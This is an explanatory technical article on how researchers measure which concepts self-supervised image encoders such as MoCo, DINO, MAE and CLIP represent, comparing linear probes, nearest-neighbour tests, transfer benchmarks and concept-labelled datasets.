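# Measuring which concepts self-supervised visual representations encode

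## What it means for an image representation to encode a concept

A self-supervised vision model is a neural network that learns from images without human labels. After training, users keep one part of it, the encoder, and usually leave its weights frozen. The encoder maps an image to a vector of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers. The vectors it produces for a set of images make up its representation.

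In this field, a concept is a property of images that people can name and label, such as an object, a part, a material ("wooden"), a texture ("striped"), a colour or a scene. Self-supervised encoders train without these labels, yet their vectors often represent the concepts in some form. Researchers use the phrase "encodes a concept" for at least four different properties of a representation, and an encoder can have one of them without the others.

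### How an encoder learns without labels

Training without labels requires a task whose right answers come from the images themselves. Most current encoders use one of four types of task, or a combination of them.

Contrastive learning trains the encoder to give similar vectors to two altered copies of one image, such as different crops with shifted colours, and dissimilar vectors to different images. The usual example is MoCo, introduced in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019). For a copy with vector q, its loss is −log[exp(q·k₊/τ) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ/τ)], where k₊ is the vector of the other copy and the sum runs over k₊ and the vectors of many other images. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss separates true matches from near ones.

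Self-distillation trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network on a different crop of the same image. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's past weights. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, the best-known version.

Clustering-based learning sorts the vectors into groups and trains the encoder to predict the group. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) presents DeepCluster, which alternates between these two steps and forms the groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020) presents SwAV, which forms the groups as training goes along and predicts one copy's group from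 the other copy.

Masked-image modelling hides part of the image and trains the network to fill it in. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes one such method, MAE, which divides each image into small square patches, hides 75% of them, and has the network reconstruct the missing pixels.

The recent large encoders mix these recipes. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) combines DINO's loss with a masked-patch loss and a normalisation step from SwAV. Its largest version has 1.1 billion parameters, and its training set has 142 million images. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled the recipe to 6.7 billion parameters and a main training set of 1.689 billion images, selected from roughly 17 billion public Instagram images. It also added "Gram anchoring", a loss that keeps the similarities between an image's patches close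 to those from an earlier stage of training. *PoseBench*, a November 2026 benchmark of vision models, still lists DINOv3 as the newest model in the DINO line.

### How people score an encoder

Nearly all the scores in this literature involve ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the frozen vectors. For each class, it learns a weight vector w and a constant b, and computes w·z + b for an image with vector z. It then predicts the class with the highest result.

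k-nearest-neighbour accuracy needs no trained classifier. The evaluator stores the vectors of all the training images, finds the k closest to a new image, and lets their labels vote. In the version that *Growing to See* (2026) describes, closeness means cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors), and nearer neighbours get heavier votes. The evaluators try k at 10, 20, 100 and 200 and keep whichever scores best on the validation images, which flatters every encoder a little.

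Fine-tuning is a different kind of test because it changes the encoder. *CODI* (2026) describes it as adding a new linear classifier and then updating the whole network together with the classifier. For DINOv2, Oquab and colleagues got 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe and 88.5% after fine-tuning. Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026) object in *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* that fine-tuning distorts the representation under study. That objection seems right if the goal is to learn what the original encoder contained.

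Transfer accuracy is the general term for how well a pretrained encoder performs on a task it was not trained for, after someone adds a classifier or fine-tunes it. An ImageNet linear-probe score counts as transfer accuracy if the encoder was trained without the ImageNet labels.

### Four things "encodes" can mean

Someone who reports that an encoder "encodes stripes" could have any of these in mind:

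- The information is present. Some procedure, however elaborate, could work out from the vector whether the image has stripes.
- A simple predictor can read it out. A linear probe separates striped images from plain ones.
- Images that share it lie together. Striped images are each other's nearest neighbours, or they fill a cluster of their own.
- One unit or direction stands for it. A unit is a single coordinate of the vector; here, one unit runs high for striped images and low for the rest, or the vectors do so along one slanted direction.

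### Why the presence of information is too weak a test

Information theory makes "present" exact, and a coin is enough to show how. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits: for outcomes with probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Now suppose a friend watches the toss and reports it, but gets it wrong a quarter of the time. After the report, the odds are 3 to 1 and the remaining entropy is about 0.81 bits. The mutual information between toss and report is the drop in uncertainty:

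I(toss; report) = H(toss) − H(toss given report) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits.

A perfect reporter would give the full bit and a reporter who guesses would give none. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.)

In a set where half the images have stripes, the label "striped" plays the role of the coin, and anything computed from the image plays the role of the report. If one of two equal-sized clusters is three-quarters striped and the other is one-quarter striped, knowing an image's cluster gives 0.19 bits of information about whether it has stripes. The maximum is lower for rare concepts. A label that applies to one image in a hundred has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so no representation can share more than 0.08 bits of information with it.

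An image's raw pixels hold at least as much information about stripes, wood or French horns as any representation computed from them. This follows from the data processing inequality, which states that I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) for any function t, because an encoder is a function of the pixels. "Encodes" therefore cannot be defined as high mutual information between vector and label. As Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) point out in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, the best possible encoder by this standard would return the image unchanged.

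Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, showed that a linear classifier's accuracy can change even when the information in a representation stays the same. They encoded the top halves of handwritten digits with networks that were invertible by design, so no setting of the weights could lose information. A linear classifier identified the digit about 85% of the time from the raw pixels, and more often from the encoders' outputs after ordinary self-supervised training. When they instead trained an encoder of the same design to make linear classification as hard as possible, accuracy fell well below the pixel baseline. They also note that a PNG file holds exactly the same picture as the pixels, but a linear classifier would probably do badly on the compressed bits.

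A good encoder differs from a bad one in how much work it leaves for whoever uses the vectors. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define a measure of this in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. For a chosen family V of permitted predictors, it is the lowest average loss (−log of the probability given to the right answer) that any member of V achieves without the input, minus the lowest that any member achieves with it. This equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, and is roughly what a linear probe measures if V contains only linear classifiers. Unlike mutual information, this quantity can increase through computation. The paper's example is an encrypted message, which carries all the information of the plain text but is useless to a reader until someone decrypts it.

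The claim that an encoder encodes stripes is therefore incomplete unless it names the predictor used, such as a linear classifier. A modest score is also not good evidence of learning by itself. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* cites a result in which a small non-linear classifier on top of an untrained network reaches 12% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

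### Which changes of coordinates each sense survives

The other three senses each depend on a different aspect of how the vectors are arranged in space. For example, suppose an encoder gives each of six images two numbers. The first is 1 if the image is striped and −1 if it is plain. The second is −1 if the image is dark, 0 if it is medium, and 1 if it is light. There is one striped and one plain image at each brightness.

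We can test the encoder for "striped" in three ways: with the best possible linear probe, by giving each image the label of its nearest neighbour, and by picking the single coordinate and cut-off that work best. We can then repeat the tests after changing the coordinates. Every change in the table is exactly reversible, so all four versions of the representation carry the full 1 bit about stripes.

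| Change to the coordinates | Best linear probe | Nearest neighbour | Best single unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Rotate by 45° | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Multiply brightness by 3 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Add 3 × brightness² to the first number | 5 of 6 | at most 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

Neither the rotation nor the stretch changes the best score a linear probe can achieve. Suppose we replace every vector z with Az, where A is an invertible matrix. A probe with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw then gives the same result as the original probe with weights w, because ((A⁻¹)ᵀw)·(Az) = w·z. Adjusting the constant b compensates for any shift of the whole set. The same predictions are therefore available before and after these changes. Only a non-linear change, such as the bend in the last row, can lower the best score.

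The argument holds for a probe without regularisation, which is a penalty on large weights. With regularisation, the counterpart weights may incur a larger penalty than the originals, and the score can shift. The scale of the vectors also affects the optimiser. He et al. found that their probe on MoCo worked best with no weight penalty and a learning rate of 30, which is far larger than usual. They took this as a hint that the vectors' magnitudes differ substantially from those of a network trained with labels. Some current recipes deal with scale beforehand. For example, the one in *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) normalises each coordinate before the linear layer.

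Nearest neighbours are much more fragile. Rotating or shifting the set preserves every distance, and scaling it uniformly multiplies every distance by the same factor, so the order of neighbours doesn't change. Other transformations are not guaranteed to preserve that order. The stretch in the table pushes images of different brightness 3 units apart while striped and plain stay 2 apart, so the nearest neighbour of every striped image is plain, and vice versa. The stretch also changes the clusters from k-means, because the algorithm minimises squared distances. With two clusters, k-means splits the original six images into striped and plain. After the stretch, it separates one brightness level from the other two, so each cluster is half striped and the information that the cluster gives about stripes drops from 1 bit to 0.

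Even a shift can change cosine similarity, the usual choice for k-nearest-neighbour scores, because it measures angles from the origin. Evaluators can also undo some stretches before they measure. *Masked Swingers* (2026) describes first rescaling every coordinate to the same spread. This would undo the stretch in the table, but not a stretch along a direction that isn't a coordinate axis. Two groups that report "k-NN accuracy" for the same encoder may therefore have measured somewhat different things.

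Single units have the opposite weakness. Stretching a coordinate does no harm if the evaluator can move the cut-off, but rotation does, because each new coordinate mixes stripes and brightness, and no cut-off on either one sorts all six images. Researchers have since tested this by rotating the representation of a real trained network. A search over all directions still works after rotation, because the direction that separates the images rotates with the points.

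So the senses cannot be ranked from weak to strong. The stretched encoder passes the linear probe but fails on neighbours. Laina and colleagues illustrate the converse with four tight clusters in a plane: red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. When clusters of the same colour sit at opposite corners, no straight line separates red from blue. A linear probe for colour then scores 50%, which is chance, even though each cluster is easy to name. To fix this, they use a reverse probe, which predicts the cluster from the labels.

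Vectors can also be close together for reasons unrelated to a concept. Yu and colleagues ran k-means on internal vectors for image patches across eight self-supervised encoders. In MAE, patches from the bottom-left corner of different images fell into the same cluster, so that cluster represented a position in the frame.

### The same split in real encoders

Encoders with similar linear-probe scores can differ on nearest neighbours, as we would expect if the two measures respond to different aspects of the geometry. Caron and colleagues compared SwAV and DINO on the same type of network, a ResNet-50. Both score 75.3% with a linear probe, but with nearest neighbours SwAV scores 65.7% and DINO 67.5%. Oquab and colleagues found a wider gap between two other self-supervised encoders, Mugs and iBOT, which score 82.1% and 82.3% with a linear probe but 80.2% and 72.9% with nearest neighbours. MAE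 drops the most, from 76.6% to 49.4%, perhaps because its loss never compares the vectors of two images, so nothing in training directly pulls similar images together.

The ranking of two models can even depend on whether they are tested with nearest neighbours or a linear probe. Siméoni and colleagues trained one model on raw web images and another on a set balanced by clustering. The raw-data model scored higher with nearest neighbours (80.1% against 79.4%) and lower with the linear probe (84.8% against 85.4%). Both differences are under a point, so they could easily be chance.

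These comparisons are only suggestive, because encoders that differ in training method or data probably differ in what information they keep as well as in how they arrange it. The closest to a controlled comparison is from Oquab and colleagues, who trained DINOv2 with and without a loss term that spreads apart the vectors in a batch. Adding the term raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet only from 85.3% to 85.8%, but it raised the score on a landmark-retrieval task from 55.6 to 63.9. The retrieval task ranks photographs by how close their vectors are, so it depends on the spacing that the term is meant to change.

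Fine-tuning can also rank encoders differently than a linear probe does. With MAE, He and colleagues raised ImageNet accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0% by retraining just the last of the network's 24 blocks, so much of what the linear probe missed took only a little more processing to recover. MoCo v3 beats MAE on the linear probe but falls behind when the evaluator retrains one or more blocks, and with four blocks it trails by 2.6 points.

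## What a transfer score shows and what it leaves out

Transfer accuracy is the usual evidence that one encoder is better than another. It is good evidence of how useful an encoder will be on tasks like those tested, but a weak guide to which concepts it represents.

### How evaluators produce the score

In *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2021) computed transfer scores in a typical way. They resized each image in a labelled dataset, cropped the central square, and took the frozen encoder's 2,048 output numbers. They then fitted a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights, using a validation set to choose the best of 45 penalty strengths. They refitted the classifier on the training and validation images together and scored it on the test images. To get the fine-tuned scores, they updated the whole network for 5,000 steps, again choosing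 the settings on validation images.

*A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (2024) points out that researchers can't test an encoder on every task it might be used for, so they rely on a few standard protocols. This is partly why ImageNet became the default dataset. An earlier study of networks trained with labels also gave some support for this choice, finding that ImageNet accuracy strongly predicts accuracy on other classification datasets.

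*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) still calls ImageNet linear-probe accuracy the default proxy for the quality of a visual representation, and *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) describes it as a well-established benchmark.

### How well ImageNet accuracy predicts other scores

Ericsson and colleagues ran the first large test of the shortcut on self-supervised encoders. They evaluated 13 of them, plus a baseline encoder trained with labels, on 40 tasks. All 14 were ResNet-50s trained on the ImageNet images, so differences in size and training data could not explain the results. The models are old now, but the study is still the clearest demonstration of how the correlation weakens as tasks become less like ImageNet classification.

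They first converted accuracies to log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], so that a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 51%. They then computed Pearson's r between the ImageNet and transfer scores, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means there is none.

| Task | State of the encoder | r with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classification with many labelled images | Frozen | 0.93 |
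| Classification with many labelled images | Fine-tuned | 0.86 |
| Classification with few labelled images, mostly everyday photographs | Frozen | 0.83 |
| Classification with few labelled images of crops, land use, skin lesions and chest X-rays | Frozen | 0.61 |
| Drawing boxes around objects (detection) | Frozen except the last block | 0.79 |
| Drawing boxes around objects (detection) | Fine-tuned | 0.33 |
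| Estimating which way each surface faces | Frozen | 0.43 |
| Labelling every pixel (semantic segmentation) | Fine-tuned | 0.19 |

The last two tasks are dense prediction, which requires an answer for every pixel. PCL-v1 was the best encoder at segmentation, though it had the lowest average of all 14 on many-shot classification with a linear probe. For skin lesions, Ericsson and colleagues found no correlation with ImageNet accuracy. MoCo-v1, with 60.6% on ImageNet, had the highest skin-lesion score (53.8%), while SwAV, with 75.3% on ImageNet, scored 47.1%.

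The lower coefficients are imprecise because each is calculated from about 14 points. A 95% interval around 0.43 runs from slightly below zero to nearly 0.8, while the 0.93 is much more certain. The segmentation scores also all fall between 0.25 and 0.30, so a modest amount of noise could hide a real relationship.

Later work also finds that ImageNet accuracy only partly predicts performance on other tasks. *Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better* (2024) reports that the two are strongly correlated among networks trained with labels, but that the correlation drops significantly when self-supervised networks are included. Stevens compared 46 modern encoders on nine ecology tasks, such as identifying plankton, pressed plants and animals in camera-trap photographs. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variance in the average ecology score. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.55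 across all the encoders and 0.42 among those above 75% on ImageNet.

Stevens takes the second figure to mean that ImageNet accuracy becomes a worse proxy among the strongest models. That may be right, but the figure's 95% interval, 0.15 to 0.65, contains the overall figure, and leaving out the weaker models tends to lower a correlation anyway. Several of the 46 encoders also trained on pictures of organisms, so we'd expect them to do better on ecology than their ImageNet scores suggest. It does seem safe to conclude that ImageNet accuracy is a poor way to choose an encoder for ecology.

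### What the labels contribute

Even if benchmark scores correlated perfectly, they would not show which concepts an encoder represents. One reason is that the added classifier learns from labels that the encoder never had. A linear probe for ImageNet on 2,048-number vectors has about 2 million weights, which the evaluator fits using those labels. If the probe recognises zebras, the vectors must contain something that distinguishes zebras from the other classes. But the zebra photographs may not lie close together, just as the striped images did not in the stretched six-image encoder. The classifier may have found the dividing plane only because it was trained with labels.

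Testing on new images rules out pure memorisation, but not every other explanation for a high score. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) argues that a linear classifier can read the target property even from random features, if the set of features is rich enough.

Ericsson and colleagues compared two encoders on Stanford Cars, a dataset of photographs sorted by make and model, and found that their ranking reversed between a linear probe and a few-shot test. With a linear probe trained on the full training set, the baseline encoder, which was trained with ImageNet labels, reached 44.9% accuracy, and the self-supervised DeepCluster-v2 reached 58.6%. In the few-shot test, they took five car models at a time, averaged the vectors of 20 labelled images of each, and assigned every new image to the nearest average. The baseline reached 82.7% and DeepCluster-v2 69.5%.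 The two tests differ in the number of classes, so only the rankings can be compared between them. A plausible explanation for the reversal is that the baseline's vectors for each car model lie closer together, while DeepCluster-v2's contain more detail that a classifier can use if it has enough labels.

A benchmark also tests only its own labels. ImageNet's classes are mostly animals and objects, and none of them is "striped" or "wooden". A classifier can identify a zebra by its stripes, the shape of its head or the grassland behind it, and a correct answer doesn't show which it used. Success on zebras also doesn't imply that the encoder encodes stripes on a shirt.

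ImageNet accuracy can miss differences in how well encoders preserve colour. Ericsson and colleagues generated images intended to produce nearly the same encoder output as a given photograph, then compared their colours with the original. Images from the baseline encoder tended to have much cleaner colour than those from the self-supervised encoders. They suspect that self-supervised training discards colour because it rewards the encoder for ignoring colour shifts between two copies of an image. However, InfoMin, one of the self-supervised encoders, did better than the baseline in all three colour channels. BYOL, another self-supervised encoder, has a similar ImageNet accuracy to InfoMin (74.3% and 73.0%, respectively), but its squared error in the red channel was 45% higher than InfoMin's. Ericsson and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and the image-generating procedure can introduce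 errors of its own.

Averaging also hides differences between encoders. In Stevens's results, the largest DINOv2 model and AIMv2, an encoder trained on images paired with text, both score 86.7% on ImageNet. DINOv2 is far ahead on pressed plants (64.3 against 48.3, on a measure that weights all species equally) and on camera-trap animals (30.5 against 20.5), but AIMv2 is ahead on recognising what mammals are doing in videos (68.8 against 57.1). Two encoders can get the same share of ImageNet right by relying on different properties, and we can't identify those properties from the total score.

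### Two encoders with the same ImageNet score

Released encoders like these are hard to compare because they differ in size, data and training method. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed most of those differences. They compared DINO with CLIP, which trains an image encoder to match pictures with their captions. Both encoders were ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer. They were trained from scratch on the same 10 million web images for 20 epochs, with the same optimiser and learning rate, but only CLIP used the captions.

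Linear probes on the two frozen encoders gave these accuracies, in per cent:

| Dataset | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected images of the same classes) | 53.0 | 53.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten broad classes, tiny images) | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected images of the same classes) | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Flowers | 78.7 | 80.7 |
| Stanford Cars | 74.7 | 54.1 |
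| CUB (bird species) | 52.3 | 43.0 |

CLIP and DINO score almost the same on ImageNet, but CLIP is 20.6 points ahead on cars. An average over the seven datasets would put CLIP about 3 points ahead, even though DINO scores higher on five of them. Liu and colleagues conclude that captions help an encoder tell visually similar categories apart. Their flower result doesn't fit this well, because flower species also look alike and DINO is slightly better at distinguishing them. Perhaps web captions are more likely to give the make of a car than the species of a flower, but the experiment doesn't test that.

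To help explain the scores, Liu and colleagues looked for pairs of training images that were similar according to one encoder but not the other. One group had a cosine similarity above 0.8 in CLIP and below 0.5 in DINO, and another had the reverse. Pairs that were close only in CLIP tended to share a type of object or written text, even when the style or setting differed. Pairs that were close only in DINO tended to share colours and visual style.

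They then ran two small numerical checks. In the first, each image showed a different letter or digit. The average similarity between images was 0.877 in DINO and 0.713 in CLIP, so CLIP spread the characters further apart. In the second, the images showed simple patterns such as grids, dots and checks, and the averages were 0.478 in DINO and 0.497 in CLIP.

The first check somewhat supports the claim that CLIP is more sensitive to text. The second is weak evidence that DINO is more sensitive to patterns, because the gap is only 0.019 and there is no estimate of how much it would vary with other images. Comparing raw cosines between encoders can also mislead, because one encoder may give higher similarities to all pairs, related or not. A fairer check would compare each average with the same encoder's average for unrelated images.

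Lastly, Liu and colleagues connected each encoder to a language model, using the LLaVA-1.5 design, and trained the combination to answer questions about images. On two datasets that require reading text in the image, the CLIP version scored 47.5% and the DINO version 40.0%. On general questions, reasoning, and documents and charts, the two were within half a point. It's a little odd that documents and charts show almost no gap, since they are also full of text.

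The result also depends on the language model. Replacing Vicuna-7B with Qwen2-7B reduced the gap on text-reading questions from 7.5 points to 3.8 and opened a gap of 3.9 points on general questions, where there had been none. The language model acts as a very large added classifier, with 7 billion parameters, so these scores measure how well it can use the encoder as well as what the encoder contains.

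The experiment has only one training run per method, and 10 million images is a small set by current standards, so it doesn't settle how CLIP and DINO compare in general. But it shows that two encoders can match on ImageNet and still differ greatly in how easily a linear classifier can read other properties from them.

### Classes increasingly unlike the training classes

Stanford Cars and CUB are convenient datasets that happened to exist. Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*, designed a more systematic test, in which the classes move away from ImageNet's in measured steps. (They call the classes "concepts", but nearly all are kinds of things.)

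They drew on the full ImageNet collection, which has 21,841 classes arranged in WordNet, a hierarchy of English word meanings. The usual 1,000 classes are a subset of it. To measure how close two classes are, they used Lin similarity:

sim(a, b) = 2 · IC(lowest common ancestor of a and b) / [IC(a) + IC(b)]

Here IC(c) = −log p(c), and p(c) is the share of classes in the hierarchy that fall under c. For example, in a hierarchy of 1,000 classes, two classes at the bottom each have an IC of about 6.9. If their lowest common ancestor covers 10 classes, its IC is about 4.6 and the similarity is 0.67. If it covers 500, its IC is about 0.7 and the similarity is 0.10. If their only common ancestor is the root, the similarity is 0.

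Sariyildiz and colleagues scored every unused class by its similarity to the closest of the usual 1,000. After dropping classes with too few images and some other unsuitable ones, they ranked the remaining 5,146 and cut them into five levels of 1,000. Each level is about as large as ImageNet, so accuracies are comparable between levels. They then trained linear probes on 31 frozen encoders at each level.

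All 31 encoders got worse at every step away from the original 1,000 ImageNet classes, and their ranking changed. Several methods that improve label-trained networks on ImageNet by mixing or softening the labels, such as MixUp and CutMix, lost their advantage on the new classes. Small vision transformers clearly beat a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet but scored slightly below it at the most distant level. Self-supervised encoders tended to improve relative to the label-trained ResNet-50 as the distance grew, and five of them, including DINO, SwAV and BYOL, beat it at all five levels. An ImageNet score therefore partly reflects how closely a network has fitted those 1,000 classes.

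The distant levels might be harder for any network, so Sariyildiz and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each level. The frozen version fell further behind the fine-tuned one as the distance increased, which suggests that the frozen vectors contain less of the information needed to recognize the distant classes. The results also held when they measured distance by the classes' text descriptions instead of the WordNet hierarchy.

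The design is hard to repeat with today's encoders because it requires knowing which classes were in an encoder's training data. Sariyildiz and colleagues warned that they couldn't be sure of this for the models trained on web images. Few of the 5,000 classes are likely to be missing from DINOv3's training set, given its size. The test also doesn't identify what an encoder lacks when it fails on a distant class. It could be missing a texture, a part, or enough detail to separate two similar shapes.

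### Fine-tuning and the choice of settings

Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so a good score afterwards could be due to the original training or to the fine-tuning, as Sariyildiz and colleagues point out.

The ranking of two encoders can depend on whether they are frozen or fine-tuned. With a linear probe on the frozen encoder, PCL-v1 averaged 56.7% over the many-shot datasets of Ericsson and colleagues, 15.6 points below MoCo-v2. After fine-tuning, it averaged 79.9%, 2.1 points above MoCo-v2. On Stanford Cars alone, PCL-v1 rose from 12.9% to 73.2%, so the fine-tuned score doesn't show how poorly a linear classifier could tell cars apart using the original vectors. Fine-tuning can also lower accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes, MoCo-v2 fell from 74.9% to 71.3%.

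Freezing the encoder avoids this problem but leaves open many other choices that affect the score. Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *Why Prototypes Collapse* while studying a different problem. DINO and related methods compare each image's vector with learned anchor points called prototypes. Many of the prototypes become nearly identical (in DINO, only 908 of 60,000 remained distinct), so Arteaga and colleagues built a version of CARP, a similar method, that keeps its prototypes distinct.

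When Arteaga and colleagues scored their encoder with DINO's published linear-probe settings, its accuracy was substantially lower than they had expected from its nearest-neighbour scores. They suspect that those settings suit encoders whose prototypes have collapsed. They note that developers of encoders with more varied prototypes search much more widely for good settings, from 30 combinations for one method to more than 100 for DINOv2. A published linear-probe score is often the best result of such a search, so a group that searches more widely can report a higher score for the same encoder. The evaluator also decides which vectors the probe receives. Arteaga and colleagues joined the outputs of the last four layers for their small transformer, but for the larger one they used the last layer with an average over image patches.

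Even after a modest search, the two measures ranked the encoders differently. With small transformers trained for 800 epochs, Arteaga and colleagues' encoder scored higher than DINO on nearest neighbours (75.3% against 74.5%) but lower on the linear probe (76.4% against 77.0%). They think more tuning would raise the linear score, and they recommend judging their encoders mainly by nearest neighbours, which is also the measure on which their method looks best. The other possibility is that their encoder is slightly less suited to linear classification, and their experiments don't show which explanation is right.

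The name a paper gives its protocol is sometimes unreliable. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* calls its ImageNet test linear probing, but then describes freezing the encoder and using a k-nearest-neighbour classifier.

Linear-probe scores within one careful study can still be compared to a precision of about 0.2 points. Sariyildiz and colleagues tried 30 settings for every encoder at every level and repeated the whole search five times, and the results usually varied by less than that. But a half-point difference between scores from different papers may not be meaningful.

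### The case for transfer scores

Transfer scores are still useful, because many users just need an encoder that works. Someone who sorts camera-trap photographs wants high accuracy on those photographs, and the direct way to check is to measure it. They may not care whether the encoder relies on fur patterns or body shape. They would care if it relied on the background and they then moved the cameras, but a test with photographs from new locations would reveal that too.

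Ericsson and colleagues found the 0.93 correlation reassuring and concluded that ImageNet accuracy is a relevant metric for recognising natural images. They objected to relying on it for everything else and recommended a wider range of benchmarks.

Testing on a wider range of datasets does help. A reader can tell from the full table in Liu and colleagues that the two encoders differ, and roughly where, without looking at any image pairs. But the table can't show why they differ. For instance, none of its seven datasets tests for written text, so only the image pairs and later checks revealed that the encoders treat letters differently.

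Transfer scores are also hard to dispute, because the labels exist before the test, the classifier has not seen the test images, and each prediction is either right or wrong. Methods that describe what an encoder has learned often leave more room for wishful interpretation.

A linear probe's transfer accuracy can also measure how well an encoder represents concepts other than objects, if the labels name those concepts, subject to the doubts about what the classifier contributes. The suite used by Ericsson and colleagues includes one such dataset, DTD, whose labels are textures. DeepCluster-v2 scored 78.6% on it with a linear probe, against 72.2% for the baseline trained with ImageNet labels, so textures seem to be easier to read from the self-supervised encoder. But each score is an average over all the textures in the dataset, and a user who cares about stripes would need the score for stripes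 alone.

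## Choosing the concepts and the labelled images

A measure that relies on labels can only find concepts that someone has labelled. For example, Laina and colleagues found two clusters in MoCo-v2's representation that both matched the ImageNet label "French horn". They couldn't explain the difference using ImageNet's labels alone. Adding labels for people, hands and faces made it clear, apparently because some of the photographs show a person playing the horn.

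The evaluator has to choose a concept vocabulary, which is the list of concepts to test for, and a set of images labelled with those concepts.

### Where the labels come from

| Source | Images | Concepts | What a label describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden | About 30,000 from the ADE20K and Pascal datasets, plus others | 1,197 scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours | Pixels, or the whole image for scenes and textures |
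| CUB-200-2011 | 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species | 312 attributes, such as beak shape and wing colour | The whole image |
| COCO with COCO-Stuff | 164,000 everyday scenes | 80 kinds of object and 91 kinds of background, such as grass and sky | Pixels |
| Feature norms, extended to the THINGS photographs | More than 26,000, of 1,854 kinds of object | 278 properties, such as "is green" and "lays eggs" | The kind of object |

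In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built Broden by combining five existing datasets. They merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as left and right, and kept only labels with at least 10 images. The average number of images per concept ranges from 38 for scenes to 59,250 for colours. They warn that their method gives a low score to any unit that matches a concept missing from Broden, even if people can easily recognise that concept.

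Broden also doesn't label every image for every kind of concept. Its texture labels are on images from DTD, and its object labels are on images from ADE20K and Pascal. Researchers can therefore use it to test "striped" and "sofa" separately, but it has no labels for striped sofas.

In CUB, a single crowdworker labelled each photograph. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) points out that these workers were not bird experts, and that some might call a belly red where others call it rufous (reddish-brown). To reduce this noise, it gives all photographs of a species the majority label for each attribute, then drops attributes that apply to fewer than 10 species, leaving 112 attributes, which many later studies use.

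The species-level labels often don't describe the photograph. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that these labels agree with the original per-image labels on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Some disagreements are workers' mistakes, but others arise because the bird's tail is out of view or because males and females look different. A classifier that recognises the species can also get every species-level attribute right without using the attributes. The per-image labels are noisier but seem better for testing whether a vector reflects what is visible.

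COCO's labels are more reliable but cover fewer kinds of concept. The dataset has 80 object categories and 91 "stuff" classes, which are background regions without a definite shape (*A Survey on Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Image Segmentation in Real-Time*, 2020). The stuff labels come from *COCO-Stuff* (2016), which added them to all 164,000 images. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues note in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) that COCO has no attribute labels, so it can be used to test for umbrellas but not for striped ones.

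Feature norms are lists of properties that psychologists collect by asking people to describe everyday things. The best-known collection has 2,524 properties for 541 things. Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, point out that people leave out obvious properties. For example, the original norms list teeth for tigers but not for cats. To fill such gaps, they reduced the list to 278 properties and asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether each one applies to each of the 1,854 kinds of object in THINGS. The number of things that "taste good" rose from 28 to 335. For the ten properties they checked, GPT-4o recovered 94–100% of the cases that people had listed, but this check can't detect cases that GPT-4o added wrongly.

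The norms describe kinds of object, so a photograph of a tiger with its mouth shut is still labelled "has teeth". Oneata and colleagues average the vectors of all photographs of each kind, so their test measures what the encoder associates with tigers in general.

### Labelling images with expert classifiers

An expert classifier is a model trained with labels on one dataset and then used to label the images of another. This fills the gaps between datasets, because every image can get object, scene, material and texture labels. Laina and colleagues used nine such networks and a colour-naming step to label ImageNet:

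| Group | What the experts label | Number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Open Images categories; COCO objects | 600; 91 |
| Scenes | Places-365 scene types; scene attributes, such as enclosed or open | 365; 102 |
| Materials | COCO-Stuff backgrounds; materials, such as wood and brick | 91; 23 |
| Textures | DTD textures; colours | 47; 11 |
| Other | Whether there is text; sentiment; photographic style | 1; 3; 9 |

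The list includes 91 COCO objects, although most sources count 80. There are 1,343 labels in total, not counting ImageNet's 1,000. Each label becomes a 1 or a 0 for the whole image, even if the expert also located the object.

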